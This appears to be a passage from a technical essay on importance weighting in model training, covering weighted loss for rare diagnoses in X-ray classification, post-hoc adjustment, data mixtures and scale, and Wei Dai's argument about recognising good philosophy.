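Weighted training had the higher loss in every row. In every row except infiltration, its best run was worse than the worst run of the alternative. Another test on the X-rays used weights that only corrected for how common each disease was, and it had the same outcome. The final decisions differed much less, and for two of the diseases they were equally good on average.

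The weights were still necessary, but applying them during training was a mistake. For pneumonia, a model trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than one trained with them.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a loss has to train a model both to estimate how likely each diagnosis is and to choose what to report given those probabilities. Weights improve the choice, but they can reduce the reward for learning the probabilities, because better estimates barely lower the loss of a model that should nearly always report pneumonia.

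Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, and further learning would divide them into half with a 10% chance and half with a 90% chance. If cases with pneumonia are weighted 99 to 1 against cases without it, the predictions that minimize the weighted loss for true chances of 10%, 50% and 90% are 91.7%, 99% and 99.9%, so learning the distinction hardly changes the model's predictions. If the weights average 1, learning it lowers the weighted loss by 0.017, whereas without weights it lowers the loss by 0.368, about 21 times as much. Increasing all the weights together wouldn't solve this, since developers would have to shrink the training steps to compensate.

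The effect depends on the probability. If the patients start with a 1% chance and learning divides them into groups with 0.1% and 1.9%, the weights in this example *increase* the reward by about 15%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities and might be best where early learning is very easy. Pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of their X-rays, so many of the patients presumably had a low chance of it. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately from other explanations.

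A simpler explanation is statistical noise. The training set contained only about 190 X-rays with pneumonia, and a weight of 99 gave these few images nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the model could have learned peculiarities of those patients. Autor and colleagues consider the related idea that unweighted estimates are generally more precise. They object that unweighted training should then have done better even without the adjustment. I don't find this convincing, because an unadjusted model doesn't exaggerate probabilities and would score badly on a measure that rewards exaggeration, however precise its estimates were.

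Earlier research found smaller effects. According to Autor and colleagues, one study of cost-sensitive training concluded that including costs in the decision matters more than whether developers do so during training or afterwards. Some of the same researchers had also tested weighted training with pneumonia as the only diagnosis to detect, and found a small disadvantage. They suspect that the disadvantage grows with the number of classes.

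### When it is too late to adjust

Adjusting a model's probabilities after training works only on what the model has learned. Suppose a model never learned to recognize pneumonia and gives every patient the same probability, 0.3%. A weight of 99 raises this to 23%, so the model reports no cases. A weight of 999 raises it to 75%, so the model reports pneumonia in every patient. No weight can separate the sick from the healthy, because the adjustment changes equal probabilities by the same amount.

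The models in the study were unlikely to have this problem because they were large and had already learned a wide range of visual features from ImageNet. But if an autoencoder's short code leaves out the ball, or the lettering in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, no later adjustment to the picture can restore it. Later training may also fail to recover features that a network missed during pretraining.

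A picture or an essay also can't be adjusted with a simple formula, as a list of probabilities can. The nearest equivalent is to generate several versions and keep the best. That requires someone or something that can identify the best version, and it fails if, for example, none of the pictures has a well-drawn hand.

The results for X-rays and for compression models are therefore compatible. If a model can learn the important feature without help, it is better to train it without importance weights and apply them to its decisions. The weights have to be applied during training if limited capacity or training time would otherwise make the model drop the feature. A developer can check which case applies by training a small classifier to find the feature in the model's internal state, as Zhang and colleagues did with the small shape in their world models.

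### More data or a larger model

Developers can change the frequency pᵢ instead of multiplying the error. Including an example ten times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of ten, and *DataFlex* cites a proof that selecting data and mixing it in chosen proportions are both special cases of reweighting.

Ten X-rays from different patients give a model a better idea of what a disease looks like in general than ten copies of one X-ray. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on their networks' answers, and that weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

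*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that developers typically choose the proportions of different kinds of text by trying many mixtures on small models and using the best one to train a large model. One study it covers found that the mixtures ranked in much the same order on small and large models. The tests used to compare the mixtures determine what counts as important, so developers could easily leave out a subject that no test covers.

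Targeted data is the natural remedy when people can produce more of it. In 2020, Gwern and others released a set of hand images after noticing that generators drew hands badly. But for some rare content, there may be nothing left to collect. If warnings about drug interactions make up 0.1% of a trillion words, doubling their share would take another billion words of warnings. More data also helps little when something else limits the model. Wu and colleagues found that a larger code preserved far more lettering than extra images of text did.

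The other alternative is scale, which doesn't require anyone to decide what matters. In the four-component example, reducing the object's error to 0.10 without weights would take about 8.7 bits instead of 3, nearly three times the capacity. But the errors on the other components would also fall to 0.10, whereas the weight of 16 made the two largest worse. In practice, better generators have left out fewer objects.

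The wait for scale to solve a problem depends on how much other content the model would learn first. If a thousand stronger components come before the object, a weight might be the only practical way to include it. Scale also can't supply facts missing from the training data, or make an agent pursue something its reward leaves out.

### Who can recognize a good answer?

Every method that uses human judgment assumes that someone can tell what is good. Gafni and colleagues could point to faces, Rho-1 could pick out good mathematics, and the X-rays came with diagnoses. Wei Dai's comparison of hands and philosophy is about what happens when nobody can reliably tell what is good.

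Dai expected the problem with hands to be temporary. Anyone can see at a glance when a generated hand has six fingers, so developers get quick and easy feedback on each attempted solution. They also understand hand anatomy well enough to build it into a method, and they can photograph more hands if they need more examples. Dai later noted that generated hands had become much better.

Dai thinks philosophy is difficult for AI for the same reasons hands were, but lacks the features that made the difficulty with hands temporary. Good examples are scarce, make up a small part of the training data, and are mixed with plenty of unhelpful text also labeled "philosophy". People can't quickly write more good philosophy, don't have a clear account of what makes it good, and find it hard to tell whether an AI is getting better at it.

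One commenter objected that many other things are hard to evaluate, such as economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. Another commenter doubted that the problem was urgent, since AI systems could work on philosophy later as long as people hadn't lost control of the future by then. Both objections are about how much the problem matters, and neither offers a way to recognize good philosophy.

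In a third exchange, which bears directly on reweighting, a commenter pointed out that "no training data" could mean either that good philosophy exists and experts can recognize it, but it is hard to find and collect, or that people can't reliably tell good philosophy from bad. Dai thought either could be true.

In the first case, a method like Rho-1 might work. Philosophers would assemble a small collection of excellent arguments, and a reference model trained on it would find similar material in a larger body of text. In the second case, the collection would reflect whatever its editors found persuasive. A larger weight would then make the model better at producing persuasive arguments, including bad ones, and the editors would have no way to notice.
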